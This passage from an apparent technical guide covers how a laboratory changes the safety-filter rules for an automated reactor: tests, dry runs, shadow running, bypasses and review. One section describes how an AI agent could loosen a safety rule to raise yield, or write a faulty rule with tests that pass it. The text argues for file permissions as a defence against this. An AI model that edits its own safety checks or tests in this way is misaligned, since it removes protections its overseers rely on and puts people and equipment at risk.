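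Neither document normally applies to a research group with a small flask. OSHA's process standard applies above threshold quantities, such as 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable liquid in one place, and the reactor holds about a quarter of a litre. IEC 61511 covers process plants. American research laboratories more often come under a separate OSHA rule for laboratories, which requires a written chemical hygiene plan. The plan must state which operations need prior approval, and the employer must review it at least once a year. The rule doesn't mention safety filters, but a laboratory can add "any edit to the filter's rules" to its list of operations that need approval. It can also use a scaled-down version of the rest of the industrial procedure.

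### Raising the jacket limit from 60 to 75 °C

The quickest way to grant the chemist's request would be to change 60 to 75 in the rule file. The new number is acceptable for the step the chemist has in mind, but the rule applies to every step.

Suppose a script starts a 5 mL portion of B when the contents are at 67 °C. Under the old jacket limit, the jacket is no hotter than 60 °C and cools the flask, but the new limit allows it to be at 75 °C and keep heating the flask. If the portion is slow to react, the contents may reach 75 °C first and then rise by another 6 °C, to 81 °C. The 68 °C limit on dosing hasn't changed, but it depended on a cooler jacket. Someone who had written down that assumption would find the problem quickly.

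A second conflict arises if the laboratory has adopted the rule that doses inhibitor automatically above 70 °C. That rule would treat the warming step as an emergency, and the inhibitor would ruin every finished batch.

A reviewer who did not write the request should look for such effects, with the HAZOP worksheet on the table. The reviewer's most useful question here is which mixture decomposes at 75 °C. Suppose the chemist's measurements show that it is the mixture with unreacted B, and that the finished product is stable up to 110 °C. The higher jacket temperature is then reasonable, but only after B has gone. The one-number request becomes three rules:

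1. The jacket set-point may be between 60 and 75 °C only after the measured heat shows that the last portion of B has reacted.
2. The filter refuses B while the measured temperature of the jacket is above 60 °C.
3. During warming, the automatic inhibitor dose starts when the contents are 3 °C hotter than the jacket, because only a reaction can make them hotter.

The second rule uses a measurement because a jacket stays hot for several minutes after a script has lowered its set-point.

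#### Regression tests and dry runs

People repeat regression tests after a change to find out whether it has broken something that used to work. The reactor already has twelve for the dosing limits, and their verdicts should stay the same. The first two new rules need pairs of tests at their limits: 60.0 and 60.1 °C while B remains, 75.0 and 75.1 °C after it has reacted, and a dose of B with the jacket at 60.0 and 60.1 °C. The third rule needs tests of when the inhibitor dose starts. The reviewer should write down the correct verdicts. If a rule's author can also edit them, the author may make a failing test pass without fixing the fault it found.

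*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* replaced only the instrument with a simulator and left the agent, the analysis tools and the submission checks unchanged. In 23 simulated campaigns, the simulator returned files that the real instrument had recorded earlier. The paper used these campaigns to study how the agent chose samples, but a laboratory could use the same setup to compare two versions of its rules. It should replay a fixed list of commands, because a language model may send different commands each time and hide the effect of the rule change. The reactor's archived data also contain no runs with a flask at 75 °C, because the old rule prevented them.

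A solvent-only run on the real equipment can fill part of that gap. *Self-Building Labs* (2026) describes an AI agent that built a digital twin (a simulation of a particular piece of equipment) for RoboChem-Flex, a platform that carries out light-driven reactions in narrow tubes. The agent took about 90 minutes to build the twin and model the platform's 28 fluid channels. It then calibrated the model with acetonitrile, a solvent, while the lamp was off. It used the model to calculate when liquid would arrive downstream, including for pump programmes not used in the calibration. After replacing a tube, a laboratory could repeat the solvent-only run and compare the arrival times. If they no longer match, any rule that relies on the model is out of date.

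In a dry run of the jacket, the team fills the flask with water and requests a jacket temperature of 75 °C. The circulator may overshoot and briefly heat the jacket to 79 °C, which a simulator that models a perfect circulator would not show.

The preview that Müller and colleagues used for the same platform takes even less effort. Before their agent communicated with any hardware, it displayed its experimental request as structured text for the operator to inspect. It was also important to check what the equipment could actually do, because the operator's table and the platform's general description both allowed any light intensity from 0 to 100%, but the reactor's lamp array had only five settings. A rule file copied from the general description would have been wrong for that lamp, and a corrected file might become wrong again whenever somebody fitted a different one.

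#### Replays, shadow running and release

The team then reruns its accident replays. The heating command at T2 Laboratories is the most relevant because the new rules allow more heating. If the old version blocked that command and the new version allows it, the team should stop the release. If both versions block it, the change has not removed this protection.

Next, the new rules run in shadow mode while the old ones stay in force. After an ordinary batch, the jacket cools faster than the flask, and for several minutes the contents are more than 3 °C hotter than the jacket, so the third rule would have dosed inhibitor into a finished batch every evening. The team can correct the rule by also requiring the temperature of the contents to be rising. Shadow mode can't test the warming step, because the old rules still keep the jacket at 60 °C.

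The first real batches with the new rules should therefore be small and made in one reactor with a chemist in the room, before any unattended runs. Ten good batches are weak evidence that the new step works, because a step that goes wrong in one batch out of twenty still has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of going right in all of the first ten. The main benefit of a staged release is that an early failure damages one small batch instead of several large ones.

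Every release needs a version number that covers the rules, the configuration files and the filter program together. RABIT's configuration errors show why the configuration files need to be included. The release record should also name the solvent, the firmware versions, the reason for the change, the reviewer and the test results. Each entry in the command log should include the version used to check the command, so that investigators can tell which rules were in force at the time of an accident.

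*PUDA* can help detect altered records. It computes a hash, a short code derived from all of a project's data, which changes if anyone edits a protocol, a run or a measurement. The hash doesn't show whether anyone approved the edit, and a person with full access could alter the data and compute a new hash, so the laboratory should keep a copy of the original elsewhere. *PUDA* also lists the fields it logs for each command. These include the run, step, machine and time, but not the version of the driver, the code that operates the machine. The version would be worth adding in a laboratory that changes its drivers.

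Finally, the team needs a procedure for restoring the old rules, and should practise it. Restoring the old file is easy, but the timing matters because the old inhibitor rule will fire at once if a finished batch is at 74 °C. The instructions should say to stop the pump and cool the flask below 60 °C before switching versions, unless the new rules are causing the danger.

### Which evidence survives the change

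After each edit to the rules, it is sensible to repeat the checks whose results depended on what changed. Repeating every check would be wasteful, though it would be reckless to skip them all.

| Earlier evidence | After the change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP rows on the cold flask and the wrong bottle | Still holds | The warming step comes after B has reacted |
| HAZOP rows on high temperature and reverse flow | Review again | A hotter flask has less margin and more vapour pressure |
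| Decision table and solver checks | Run again | The new rules may conflict with the old ones |
| Tests at the dosing limits | Run again, with the same verdicts | The limits are the same but the program around them has changed |
| Measured delay of the torque sensor | Still holds | Nobody has changed the sensor or its wiring |
| False-alarm counts for heating commands | Gather again | The filter now judges these commands differently |
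| Record of unsafe heating commands stopped | Start again from zero | The old record tested a different rule |

The changes in the sixth and seventh rows set validation back the most, because some of the earlier evidence no longer applies. Suppose the filter had stopped 299 unsafe commands without a miss, which supports a miss rate of at most 1%, and 40 of them were heating commands. If the heating rules then change, the other 259 results still count as evidence about the unchanged rules, provided that the team has confirmed by regression tests that those rules behave as before. But the 1% figure can't be applied to the new version as a whole, because the new heating rules have no operating record yet.

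Müller and colleagues had to sort old evidence in this way during a campaign on another platform, which mixes liquids and measures the angle at which a droplet meets a surface. The original campaign allowed up to 60% ethanol, but the available stock solutions and wells could produce only about 50%. With the operator's approval, the agent lowered the limit and carried over 13 valid measurements, which was justified because a droplet's angle doesn't depend on the limit in the file.

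The campaign program had a second fault. Whenever a measurement failed, it recorded an angle of 180°, so the optimiser treated missing results as very bad ones and moved away from promising mixtures. After reviewing the results, the agent started a third campaign with the 18 valid measurements from the first two and left out the invented values. These were measurements of droplets, not safety, but a laboratory can sort its old test results in the same way, keeping those that are still valid and leaving out those affected by a fault.

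### Temporary bypasses

Suppose the torque sensor on the stirrer breaks and the replacement takes three days to arrive. The mixing rule now blocks every dose of B, even though the stirrer still works, so somebody will want to switch the rule off for those three days.

This can be acceptable if the bypass has an owner, an expiry time and some other protection. The owner is a named person who knows that the rule is off and has to turn it back on. The bypass should expire automatically, and the filter should not start a portion of B that the pump can't finish before then. In place of the rule, a technician could watch the blades during each dose with a hand on a switch that cuts the pump's power. Similarly, IEC 61511 allows a plant to keep operating with a bypassed safety device only if compensating measures reduce the risk enough.

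The bypass should also be narrow, covering only the mixing condition for B on this reactor and leaving the limits on temperature, rate and volume in force. People build a single "disable filter" button instead, presumably because it is much easier to build.

A three-day bypass switches a rule off for 0.8% of the year. If the rule is supposed to fail at most 1% of the time, one such bypass without compensating protection would use up most of that allowance. It would also exceed the 0.4% lost to undetected sensor faults with monthly testing. A laboratory should therefore add up the hours that each rule spends switched off. A bypass that comes up for its third renewal has become a permanent change and needs the full review.

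### Emergency tightening

Loosening a rule can usually wait, because the delay only loses time. Tightening a rule after a near-miss is more urgent, because a delay could allow a repeat. If a batch has foamed over with the jacket at 58 °C, a technician should be able to block similar batches without waiting for Thursday's meeting.

Yet a stricter rule is not always safer. If the technician lowers the jacket limit to 20 °C while a portion of B is in the flask, and the filter cools the jacket to match, the flask may cool before the portion has reacted. A ban on all use of the dosing pump would also block the inhibitor. CrowdStrike's faulty file was a tightening too, meant to detect more attacks. CrowdStrike sent such files by a faster route than program updates because it needed to respond quickly to new threats.

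The fast path should therefore skip the waiting but keep the automatic tests, which take minutes. Better still, the laboratory can prepare a few restrictions in advance, such as "start no new batch" and "start no new portion of B", and test them in every operating mode, so that anyone in the room could switch them on. A second person reviews the decision within a day or so. Unlike a bypass, an emergency restriction should stay in force until that review, because the hazard would return if the restriction expired automatically.

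### Who may change the rules

An AI agent can be good at proposing changes. For example, it can read a month of refusals overnight, notice that most false alarms come from doses at 34 °C, and draft a new limit with the reason for it and the tests. A person might take a day to do this, or never do it.

The agent should not be able to approve or install its own proposals. If its task is to raise the yield and a rule blocks the conditions with the highest yield, loosening the rule is the most direct way to a better result. An incomplete objective is enough to cause this, even without bad intentions. An agent can also misread a safety manual and repeat the mistake in both the rule and its tests, so the faulty rule passes. The laboratory should enforce this restriction with file permissions, because a written instruction is weaker, as the *APEXA* tests showed.

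The strictest arrangement keeps the agent away from anything that operates the hardware, but *PUDA* lets a coding agent revise the drivers between runs, for example after studying earlier results. During an experiment, its agents write only the protocols. Revised drivers become available only after review, validation and a restart of the service that runs the instrument. *PUDA* does not specify what the validation must include, and its simulator is still future work, so for now a laboratory would have to supply its own mock equipment and tests.

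Changes are easier to review when the files are readable. Yang and colleagues want experiments to be written as version-controlled text, in which a pump command states the flow rate and volume in words and numbers, replacing code that sent the pump a string of bytes. A reviewer can immediately see that a flow rate has changed from 4 to 40 in the text, but would need the pump's manual to find the same change in the bytes. Yang and colleagues tested the approach in a working battery laboratory by measuring the conductivity of a salt solution at six concentrations. The trial showed that the files can run real instruments, but it did not measure how many dangerous edits reviewers catch.

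People also need a proper way to make changes. In the dye campaign, the agent could not approve its own limits or alter the record of its actions. The one change made without approval was the researcher's higher injection limit. It was harmless, but somebody could have raised a temperature limit the same way. An amendment form that shows the old and new values and goes to a second person would take a few minutes. Busy people will keep bypassing the official process if it takes a week.

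One objection to human review is that it will become a bottleneck. Yang and colleagues expect an agent to be able to propose hundreds of experiments an hour. Müller and colleagues cite a catalysis campaign in which people spent 34.7 hours on the reasoning behind 160 experiments, or about 13 minutes each. At that pace, one person could handle about 37 experiments in an eight-hour day.

That argument is strong against approving every experiment by hand but much weaker against approving every rule change, because one approved rule set can govern hundreds of experiments. If a laboratory needs thirty new rules a day, it has a problem that faster approval won't solve. The filter's managers can also limit how many proposals an agent may submit and automatically reject those that fail the regression tests.

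The objection that review turns into a formality is harder to answer. A reviewer who has approved fifty sensible proposals will probably read the next one less carefully, and nobody can tell this from the signature. A laboratory can test reviewers by planting faults in proposals, such as swapped units or a deleted condition, with a safeguard that keeps the faulty versions from reaching the filter. A reviewer who catches all of ten planted faults could still be missing as many as 26% of faults of that kind, at 95% confidence. If the reviewer catches only four, the signature is clearly weak evidence that a proposal was checked carefully.

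The reviewer can also write down the verdicts they expect for a few commands before seeing the author's tests. For the jacket, the commands might include dosing B with the jacket at 70 °C and requesting 75 °C while B is still reacting. This takes about ten minutes and is difficult to do without reading the change.
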